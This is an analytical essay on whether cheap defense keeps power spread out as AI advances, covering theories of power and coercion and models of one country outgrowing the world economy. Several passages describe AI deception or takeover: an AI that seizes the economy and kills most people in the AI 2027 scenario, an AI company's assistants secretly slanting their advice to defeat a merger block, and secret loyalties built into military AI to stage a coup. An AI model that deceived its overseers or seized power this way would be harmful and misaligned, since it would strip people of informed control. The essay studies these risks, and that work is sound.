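# Non-coercive routes to AI dominance and the limits of cheap defense

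## Why cheap defense might not keep power spread out

Some people who study the competition between governments and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems worry that the winner could come to rule everyone else. They usually picture the AI leader, meaning the country or company with the most capable AI systems at a given time, using better weapons and cyberattacks to dictate terms to its rivals. One hopeful reply is that AI could also make defense cheap enough for small countries and ordinary institutions to protect themselves. The leader's weapons would then gain it little, and power would stay spread out.

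The argument from cheap defense covers only conquest. Countries and companies also gain influence by growing richer than their neighbors, selling things that customers come to rely on, or winning over legislators. It is an open question whether a country or company that leads in AI could gain control this way, and even strong, widespread defenses might not prevent it.

### The offense-defense balance

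The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defending against it. Suppose a large country can spend $100 billion on an attack and its small neighbor can spend $10 billion on defense. If it takes $2 of defense to stop each $1 of attack, the neighbor would need $200 billion, and it loses. If it takes 5 cents, the neighbor needs $5 billion and is safe. The neighbor can protect itself only if stopping each $1 of attack costs 10 cents or less, because it has a tenth of the attacker's money. Cheap defense is a state of technology in which weaker actors can afford to protect themselves against a stronger attacker.

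Whether defense counts as cheap therefore depends on the gap in resources as well as on the technology. Suppose the large country grows until it can spend $1 trillion on the attack, while the neighbor's resources stay the same. At 5 cents per dollar, the neighbor now needs $50 billion, five times what it has, even though the technology hasn't changed.

### Buterin's argument from cheap defense to diffuse power

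The best-known advocate of cheap defense is Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. He calls his program d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that harm them, without giving central authorities more power. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that the two aims belong together because decentralized, democratic and liberal political systems do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and, eventually, rule by the strongest.

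Buterin does not set the reasoning out in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A leader that wants control over others has to attack them or credibly threaten to.
2. When defense is cheap, attacks fail, or fail often enough that the leader does not try.
3. Weaker actors will build these defenses and keep them in their own hands.
4. Actors that nobody can subdue go on making their own decisions, so power stays spread out.

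Buterin has put most of his effort into showing that attacks would fail. He made the case at length in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI system with its own goals gains control of the economy and, in mid-2030, kills most people with engineered diseases and the few survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the leader's powers grow enormously in this story while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that a civilization capable of such cures could also protect its air.

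He estimates that better filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks a reduction in that range would stop even measles. But the figures are guesses, and each measles patient infects some 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so only a reduction in the upper part of his range would be enough. On computer security, he expects defenders to win in the long run because software developers with AI tools can find the flaws in a program before releasing it. He concedes that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in the field.

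Buterin argues that defenses need not be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The attacker in *AI 2027* is an AI, but a government with a comfortable position to lose would have the same reason to hold back.

The step about weaker actors building their own defenses is shakier, and Buterin says so. In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted, he makes success depend on three conditions:

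- Local authorities, and not puppets of the leader, run physical security.
- The leader cannot hack everyone's defenses and switch them off at once.
- The leader does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

He thinks the condition about local authorities may or may not hold. Governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis contractor, or they might combine local and open-source technology.

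Ownership also matters to him for an older reason. He wants defense on the model of Switzerland, or of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where people long lived beyond the reach of states, and he contrasts both with the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. A castle was good defense, but it protected the independence of the lord who owned it, and the peasants outside the walls answered to that lord.

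Buterin also grants that defense stops working if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He therefore favors technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, imitation or theft. He is not confident that rivals would keep up. In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he discussed a world of many competing AIs, none strong enough to dominate. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, a 20 percent lead remains a 20 percent lead, but if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, a small lead widens. A single large discovery might also let whoever made it find the next ones first. Kokotajlo expects power to have concentrated too far by then for rivals' defenses to save them.

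### The premise that control requires attack

All of this concerns attacks and defenses. The first step, that a leader can gain control only by attacking or threatening, gets much less support, but the conclusion depends on it.

Buterin does use the word "attack" broadly. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a passage from his 2023 essay on techno-optimism that describes attacking people as doing things that go against their interests and "that they feel the need to react to". This includes scams and propaganda as well as missiles. His July 2025 essay has a section on AI systems with superhuman skill at persuasion, where he proposes a personal AI that runs on the user's own device, is loyal to the user, and checks what others are telling them.

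But much of what an AI leader might do would give others no need to react. A finance ministry might, for example, accept an offer to move its tax administration onto a foreign company's AI system because the system is better and costs less. Some years later, its own staff may no longer know how to run the old process, and the supplier may have a strong bargaining position. No one attacked the ministry, and it never had cause to raise an alarm. On most theories of power, the supplier has gained power, whether or not its later bargaining amounts to coercion.

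The setting Buterin most admires still allows dominance without coercion. In the passage Nielsen quotes, Switzerland and the island states flourish because voluntary trade is easy and invasion is hard. Mountains can stop an army, but they don't stop a software contract, and few people would want them to. Deterrence has a similar limit, because it gives a powerful leader a reason not to attack but doesn't reduce that leader's power.

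The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination by any means, violent or not. A country might have such an advantage because it could disarm every army on Earth, or because every other government ran on its systems and could not do without them. Cheap defense would stop the country from disarming the armies, but it would not make the other governments less dependent.

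Five routes to control without attack deserve separate treatment.

- Through economic growth, a leader could come to produce more than everyone else combined, a possibility that the researcher Tom Davidson has analyzed for countries.
- Through dependence, customers and governments could come to rely on a supplier whose loss would do them serious harm before they found a replacement.
- Through standards, a leader's technical conventions could become the ones that everybody has to follow because nearly everybody else does.
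- Through the assistants that people consult, a company could shape what billions of users believe and choose.
- Through lawful politics, a company could use lobbying, donations and its weight as a taxpayer to obtain the laws it wants.

The routes can reinforce one another, as in a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, where Apex holds three of nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The proposal fails after the council's economic models predict collapse if he goes ahead and citizens'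 own AI assistants defend the merger. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the executives could seize control of the council outright but don't need to.

The story makes the possibility vivid but doesn't show how likely it is. It also relies on Apex's systems secretly slanting their advice in the company's favor. Without that deception, the president might well have blocked the merger. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or interference with what people know would matter most, and the organization worries chiefly about the three combined.

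Cheap defense would still be of some use against a leader that never attacks. A country that nobody can invade is free to refuse the contract, tax the supplier or build a substitute, and the supplier's home government cannot use military force to stop it. But the right to refuse is worth less if refusing leaves hospitals without their diagnostic systems for two years, and defense does little to reduce that harm.

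### A lead is not yet control

An actor has a lead when it has better models, more computing power or more revenue than its nearest rival. It has control over others to the extent that it can get them to decide as it wishes even when they would rather decide differently, so control is visible when the two sides disagree. Suppose a company serves 90 percent of the market for AI assistants and its government orders it to split in two. If the company complies, it had an enormous lead but no control over the government. A much smaller firm that runs a city's only benefits system may be able to hold off a decision that the city council wants to make.

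80,000 Hours similarly observes that very good AI does not automatically put its owner in charge of key institutions. People who hold power now will fight to keep it. There is also no single institution to capture, since even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions.

It also matters whether the leader is a country or a company. A country has territory, courts, taxes and an army, and it can give orders to the companies inside its borders, whereas a company is subject to the law of the countries where it operates. A country can lead the world through several companies, none of which is far ahead of the others. A leading country might come to direct other countries, while a leading company might come to direct its customers or its own government. The two kinds of lead could also merge. Companies have the most advanced AI now, and 80,000 Hours expects governments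 to seek more control over it, possibly by combining development into a single project.

Buterin's argument applies better to a leading country than to a leading company. Air filters and missile shields protect a small state from an invader, but they don't stop a company from gaining influence through sales. A company's leaders might also use force, for instance by building secret loyalties into the AI systems that an army uses and then staging a coup, and better security would help against that. But a company that stays within the law can gain power only in ways that involve no attack.

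In his notes on Buterin, Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, says he is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft are not a lot worse than they are. Apple cannot put him in prison, and in principle he can take his business elsewhere. But he writes that it is very hard in practice to opt out of all three companies entirely, and that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans. Hundreds of millions of people already depend on a few suppliers that nobody forced on them, but so far that dependence has not turned into anything like political rule.

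Measured by output, the world is some way from dominance by one country or company. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent. The country figure is approximate, since the United States produces about a quarter at market exchange rates and slightly more on some counts. The company example is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6 percent of a $110 trillion world economy. That overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while world output counts only the value each firm adds.

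A country with a quarter of world output would have to triple in size relative to everyone else to match the rest of the world combined. A company with Walmart's share would have to grow about 160-fold. But shares of output do not measure dependence, standards or advice, and a company could become hard to refuse through any of these while its revenue was still tiny compared with the world economy.

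## What counts as power and what counts as coercion

A company that its customers find hard to refuse seems to have power over them, even if it has never threatened anyone. Whether it actually has power over them, or has coerced them, depends on definitions that social scientists and philosophers have disputed for about a century. Control without coercion is impossible under some of these definitions and common under others.

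### Prevailing over resistance

Most accounts of power start from the German sociologist Max Weber. *Studying Power*, a page on the website Who Rules America, quotes his definition of power as the chance that people can realize their own will "even against the resistance of others". The word "even" means that resistance need not occur, so a government that nobody dares to defy is still powerful.

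In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl tried to make power measurable. He proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". A policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight ahead. If Dahl stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would do so, but this would not show that he had power over them, because they would have kept right anyway.

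Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

Suppose a student named Jones has 1 chance in 100 of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him if he doesn't, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat made no difference, his power would be zero. Power can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy, who would have stayed home if he hadn't been asked, goes swimming.

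A full description of A's power also gives its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them) and its scope (which of B's actions A can affect). For an AI company, the base might be its data centers, the means might be a promise to build another one, and the scope might include a state's tax law but not its schools.

Dahl saw no valid way to add up power across different scopes. He could get ten students to show up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought nobody could say, except arbitrarily, which of them had more power. It is just as hard to rank a company that slightly shifts the opinions of a billion users against one that can dictate a single ministry's budget.

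### Power without a visible contest

In *Power* (2021; first edition 1974), Steven Lukes recounts how Dahl studied power in New Haven. Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, recorded who had proposed or vetoed what, and counted each participant's successes and defeats. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues and that no single elite ruled the city.

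The political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz objected that such a count leaves out every issue that never reached a decision. Their *Two Faces of Power* (1962) discusses a New Haven citizens' commission that had never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor, who was good at guessing what it would accept, proposed nothing it would oppose.

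In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) use the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues. Suppose a legislature relies on an AI company's staff to draft its committees' agendas. The legislature might spend years on how chatbots should talk to children and never discuss whether to break up the company. AI assistants might similarly affect which questions the public thinks to raise.

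The two also separated five ways in which A can get what A wants from B. Lukes summarizes the version in their later book:

- Coercion: the two disagree, and B complies because A threatens a sanction.
- Influence: A changes B's course without threatening any severe loss.
- Authority: B complies because A's command seems reasonable by B's own values.
- Force: A gets the result despite B's refusal, by taking the choice away.
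- Manipulation, which they treat as a kind of force: B complies without recognizing where the demand came from or what exactly it was.

An observer often can't tell from behavior alone why someone complied. In an example from Bachrach and Baratz, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. If he feared being shot, the sentry had power over him. If he was a trained soldier who believed in obeying sentries, he would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. A hospital that follows its AI supplier's recommendations may do so because it trusts the supplier, fears losing the service, or doesn't know that the supplier has tuned the system to favor its own products.

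Lukes thinks Bachrach and Baratz define power too narrowly, because they still look for a grievance. If they find none, even a hidden one, they have to presume that people really agree. Lukes argues that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising, by shaping what people perceive and want so that they accept their place, whether because they see no alternative, think it natural, or value it. He calls this the third dimension of power, the first two being winning decisions and controlling the agenda.

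An analyst who says people want the wrong things must claim to know their interests better than they do. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, objected that an analyst who can blame any disagreement on "false consciousness" makes his theory impossible to disprove. Lukes answers that claims about people's real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

His best example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, which compared two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the smoke in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation for power, which kept the issue from coming up even though the company did little about it openly. People in Gary presumably didn't want to breathe smoke, and East Chicago gives some idea of what they would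 have done without one dominant employer. But the comparison covers only two towns, which also differed in how strong their party organizations were.

Lukes originally said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He later considered this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because powerful people can also advance others' interests. An AI leader could therefore have great power over customers even if it serves them well and they are glad of it.

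### Structural power and the problem of luck

The British political economist Susan Strange was interested in power that involves no orders. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes her definition of structural power, which includes "the power to decide how things shall be done". Dahl's policeman directs the traffic, whereas an actor with structural power decides where the roads go. Strange's book *States and Markets* divides the world economy into four structures:

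- Security: who protects whom, and on what terms.
- Production: what people make, who makes it and how.
- Finance: who can obtain credit.
- Knowledge: what people know and believe, and who has access to it.

A country whose companies supplied most of the world's AI systems might have structural power over production and knowledge while other countries still provided most of the credit and military protection. Albert Hirschman's and Richard Emerson's theories of dependence explain one way to gain such power.

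Strange's idea covers most of what worries people about a peaceful AI leader, but its breadth makes it hard to test. Even *Strangely Inspired*, a recent defense of her framework, recommends it only with modifications. One difficulty is that an actor can benefit from an arrangement without having any power over it.

*Power and Luck* (2012) explains how the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Suppose an AI company wants a low tax on data centers. The legislature would keep the tax low with probability 0.80 if the company did nothing and 0.85 if it lobbied. The company's luck is 0.80 and its decisiveness is only 0.05, even though it gets its way 85 percent of the time when it lobbies.

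Whether the other 80 points are luck depends on the legislators' reasons. If they fear that the company will leave, its position explains the result, and Strange would call that power. If they would keep the tax low for any industry, the company is just lucky. A researcher could compare the state with a similar one where no AI company is a large employer, much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. The world economy usually has no comparison case, so claims about structural power on that scale are much harder to check.

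### How writers on AI define power

Recent work on AI and concentrated power mostly draws on Weber and Dahl. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favors, "including over the resistance of others". Their definition explicitly includes outcomes that nobody resists. This covers the cases that interested Lukes and Strange, but it also makes it harder to tell power from luck.

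The paper calls a concentration of power extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire it, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. None of this requires force. The paper's examples include a country whose economy far outgrows the rest of the world's and a company that dictates terms because governments depend on its infrastructure.

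Stead and Hobbs also write that power derived from AI has to be exercised before it does harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree, since he holds that people are dominated if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The difference matters when a leader is so strong that nobody tests it, because it might never exercise its power.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), is about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but its distinctions also apply to countries and companies. Writers on AI often use "power" for anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or computing power. Bales separates this from power over other people, in Dahl's sense, and from people's power to do things for themselves, such as building a good life. He observes that most discussion has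 been about whether AI systems could gain vast all-purpose power, and much less about whether humans would lose power of their own as a result. Arguments about countries or companies that lead in AI have the same gap when they treat a lead as control.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion is narrower than power, and the clearest cases involve violence. A robber with a gun coerces his victim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a state's use of force or punishment to enforce its laws among the central examples. Commercial pressure is harder to classify.

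In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the recipient's choice worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. In one of his examples, a drug dealer tells an addict that he will hand over drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. If the dealer is the addict's usual supplier, he is threatening to withhold what he normally sells. If he is a stranger and the usual supplier has just gone to jail, he is making an offer. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work since Nozick's essay has judged threats against such a baseline, meaning the victim's situation before the threat.

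The same problem arises between an AI supplier and its customers. Suppose a hospital group uses a supplier's diagnostic system, which is worth $50 million a year to the group. The group also plans to back a rival's system, which would bring it another $20 million. The supplier says it will stop serving the group if the group backs the rival, so the group can't have both benefits.

| | If renewal is the normal course | If the contract would normally end |
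|---|---|---|
| What the group could expect before the proposal | $70 million (both systems) | $20 million (the rival's system) |
| Its best choice after the proposal | $50 million | $50 million |
| Change | −$20 million | +$30 million |
| The proposal is | a threat | an offer |

The group faces the same choice under either baseline and will presumably drop the rival. If it backs the rival anyway, the supplier has carried out a threat under the first baseline, but under the second the group has only turned down an offer.

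Nozick meant "expected" to cover both what usually happens and what morality requires, and these can differ. If a master who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip a beating in return for a favor, the proposal improves on what usually happens, but morality requires that the slave not be beaten in the first place. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that Nozick later set the baseline by people's prior rights alone, and that others who favor a moral baseline would also consider what produces the most good.

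If coercion means force, or a credible threat to make people worse off than they are entitled to be, then whether a supplier is coercing the hospital group depends on the group's rights. Threatening to stop supply halfway through a three-year contract is coercion, but declining to renew the contract generally isn't, even if the group has bought the system for ten years and will suffer badly without it. Refusing to renew could become coercion if competition law gave the group a right to continued supply, so whoever writes the law partly decides what counts as coercion.

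### Hale's argument that markets run on coercion

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought that definitions of this kind leave out most of the coercion in a market economy. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, starts from the fact that the government protects an owner from violence and also forces other people not to use the owner's property, even peacefully.

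He then considers a worker who owns nothing. The worker has to eat, but the law forbids him to eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines. He starves unless an owner lifts the prohibition, which owners usually do only if he works for them. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces him into wage labor. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts gives in to a milder form of the same pressure. Workers and customers apply pressure in return by withholding their labor and money, and Hale describes income as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons".

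Hale also does not accept that a clear line separates threats from promises. Suppose a driver tells a pedestrian, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care to stop my car before it hits you." The driver is promising to do something helpful, yet most people would call it a threat, because he has a duty to stop. But if coercion means threatening to violate a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If it means threatening to violate a moral duty, then calling an act coercive only repeats the judgment that it is wrong and can't be a reason for that judgment. Hale insists that, as he uses the word, calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

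Hale holds that no AI company could become dominant without coercion, because a company's power to withhold a model depends on the police enforcing laws against copying its software and breaking into its computers.

The standard objection is that Hale defines coercion too broadly for the word to distinguish anything. If the grocer, the employer and the worker who quits are all coercing someone, we need another word for what the robber does. An article from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, makes the same objection even to the economist Friedrich Hayek's much narrower definition. It says Hayek put nagging in the same category as violence, although a nagged spouse is free to leave.

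Hayek did not count most market bargaining as coercion. In a passage that *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes, he says that the conditions someone sets for a service can be coercive only if the service is crucial to the customer's existence or to what the customer most values. He thought exceptions would be rare. An AI system that a hospital cannot run without might be an exception, so a supplier's terms could become coercive as customers came to depend on its system, even if the terms never changed.

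The reply is right that a useful definition of coercion has to distinguish a robber from a grocer. But Hale's point about property still holds. A company's bargaining power rests partly on force that the state supplies.

### A working test

A route to control counts as non-coercive if the leader uses no force, makes no threat of force and breaks no law. Force includes violence, seizing property and sabotage, including cyberattacks. It does not include the ordinary enforcement of property and contracts by courts and police, because counting that as force would make every sale coercive, as Hale argued. The relevant laws are those of the places where the leader acts and, if the leader is a country, its treaties.

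The supplier that declines to renew the hospital group's contract passes the test if competition law allows it, but one that breaks the contract halfway through fails. A country that stops selling AI chips to a neighbor because the neighbor also buys from a competitor passes unless doing so breaks a treaty, though the neighbor may well call this economic coercion. A company that secretly slants its system's advice in its own favor fails where that amounts to fraud and passes where no law forbids it.

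The test is therefore lenient toward the leader, and an act can pass it and still be unfair. It also depends on the law at the time, so a company that persuades a legislature to repeal a rule can then lawfully do what the rule used to forbid. The test's advantage is that people can apply it without first agreeing on what counts as the normal course of business or what customers really want.

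## Outgrowing the rest of the world economically

Economic growth is the most clearly non-coercive route to dominance, since a country that builds factories and data centers at home uses no force and usually breaks no law. A country outgrows the world when it produces more than all other countries combined. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, is the closest to doing so today.

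In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks the country that leads in AI, meaning the United States or China, likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep others from copying its technology. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

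In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change, so a country whose economy is eight times as large as Britain's would still have one eight times as large a century later.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then expand its workforce by building chips and robots, which it can't do with human workers. The chips and robots would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. He argues that growth would therefore keep speeding up as the economy got larger.

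He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation. If Y is a country's output and k is a constant, then

dY/dt = kY²

The growth rate is output growth divided by output, or kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If output starts at Y0, the solution is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Output becomes infinite when kY0t reaches 1, and a larger economy gets there sooner. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/600. The larger economy's output then becomes infinite in year 10.

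| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy's output has nearly tripled, and it is only five years behind the larger one, since it reaches 60 in year 5 and would reach infinity in year 15. But five years is an enormous gap when the larger economy is growing tenfold in less than a year.

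Cheap defense can also stop protecting the smaller economy as the gap in resources grows. If both countries spend the same share of output on their militaries, the smaller one can defend itself at the start as long as stopping each $1 of attack costs less than 67 cents. By year 9.9, stopping each $1 of attack has to cost less than 2 cents.

A large economy does not automatically bring control. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons keep the United States from dictating to it. An economic lead might eventually overcome even nuclear deterrence if it brought a large enough lead in technology. The notes to Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A leader that used such an advantage to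 threaten others would no longer be following a non-coercive route.

### What the equation leaves out

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation can hold only until some resource runs out. It also leaves out trade and copying between countries, and it treats output as a single good, although some output, such as haircuts, can't be used to build robots. In the example, both countries start growing this way at the same time, whereas an AI leader would presumably start first.

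The exponent of 2 also matters a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a more general version from a standard model of growth. Output is AK^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which includes AI workers once they can replace people. The country spends some of its output on more capital and some on research, which raises A but with diminishing returns, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth then follows

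dY/dt ∝ Y^c

and c is above 1, so that growth accelerates, whenever β plus the returns to research exceed 1. Existing estimates put the returns to research in the United States at about 0.32, so β has to exceed only 0.68. If twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much, β is 1 and growth accelerates comfortably.

But the model also allows c to be lower than 2. If c is 1.25, the larger economy in the example raises its share from 60 to only 67 percent by growing tenfold, compared with 86 percent under Davidson's equation. To reach 98 percent, it would have to grow more than 50,000-fold instead of 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, without gains in efficiency, the sunlight reaching Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and the habitable land would allow cities to grow about a hundredfold. So if growth accelerates only mildly, a leader might run out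 of room on Earth well before it dominated.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson considers four objections to his argument, starting with trade. If countries trade freely, their economies feed one another's growth, so the equation should apply to trading blocs instead of single countries. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and grow faster. With k set so that this bloc's output becomes infinite in year 10, the American share of world output would be below 5 percent by year 9.

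He concludes that the argument holds, but only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output. He thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70 percent of world output.

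The comparison with Britain is weak support. Britain's share of world output took four centuries to grow eightfold, from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and never came near a majority. Britain also conquered a large empire during that time, so its rise is a poor example of peaceful growth.

A head start in automation might do more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. At that rate, a two-year head start would quadruple production. If the United States quadrupled its output while everyone else's stayed the same, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 57 percent. But Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because the economy would begin with hardly any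 robots, so the head start would have to be a good deal longer than two years.

A bloc could skip this step. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if any one of them stayed out.

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chip factories, for example, depend on machines built by the Dutch company ASML. Without access to them, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be very costly, but he isn't convinced that it would stop a determined leading country. If everyone's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The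 leading country could also separate from the others gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate a trade deal that kept it on course to outgrow them. And if the economy were doubling at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss.

His example assumes the break would hurt everyone equally. Suppose the leader starts at 60 and the rest of the world at 40. If the leader's output falls to a sixth because it lacks ASML's machines, and the others' output falls to a third, the leader has 10 and the others have about 13. The leader is now the smaller economy, so the equation puts it at a disadvantage. A leader would therefore need to know which side depended more on the other before it cut off trade.

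### Technological diffusion

Davidson finds the third objection fairly convincing. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that countries at the frontier have to make themselves. Such copying is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century.

AI has already spread in this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on the output. Chips and robots are also hard to keep secret because buyers can take them apart.

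He also expects diffusion for a reason that doesn't depend on spies or copying. An American lead in AI would give the country abundant mental labor, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and their systems would tell German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. A single American AI company might charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the manufacturers might keep it. In both cases the factories would be in Germany, where the government could tax them.

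Copying might still be too slow to help. If the leader's technology advanced as far in a month as it used to in several years, a rival that needed six months to take apart a robot and reproduce it would be copying something obsolete. The rival could keep up only if AI sped up its copying nearly as much as it sped up the leader's inventing. That would depend on how far behind the rival's own AI was and on whether the leader's companies would sell it their best systems.

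To prevent diffusion, a government would have to stop its companies from making many profitable sales. Each sale would make the country richer today but reduce its share of future world output, because the buyer's country would learn from the product. A single company has no reason to care about this loss because it falls on the country as a whole. Davidson doubts the United States is coordinated enough to block such sales, and he thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer.

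He sees two ways the effort might happen anyway. A small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips into restrictions on AGI itself. He considers the second more likely. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

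History gives some reason to doubt that such controls would hold. Erdil and Besiroglu recount how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government repealed the bans once it saw they were futile. Advanced chips are easier to control than spinning machines were, because only a few factories can make them, but AI software is harder, because anyone who steals it can copy it perfectly.

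Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the rest of the world would set a precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country doesn't face this problem because its government can stop part of the country from breaking away. The objection is therefore stronger against an alliance than against a country, although only the alliance has half of world output today.

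### Whether blocking diffusion is coercive

A country that refuses to sell AI systems or chips abroad is not coercing anyone under the working test, as long as it breaks no treaty. Export controls could break one, because world trade rules generally forbid members from restricting exports, except for national security. A bloc that restricted exports only to military rivals would have a stronger legal case than one that openly aimed to outgrow everyone else.

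The measures needed to enforce the controls are less certain to pass the test. The leader would fail it by raiding foreign laboratories, sabotaging rival chip factories or blockading ports to stop smugglers. But it could threaten to cut off an ally's access to AI unless the ally stopped supplying a rival. Even if the ally found this coercive, the leader would pass as long as the demand broke no law or treaty.

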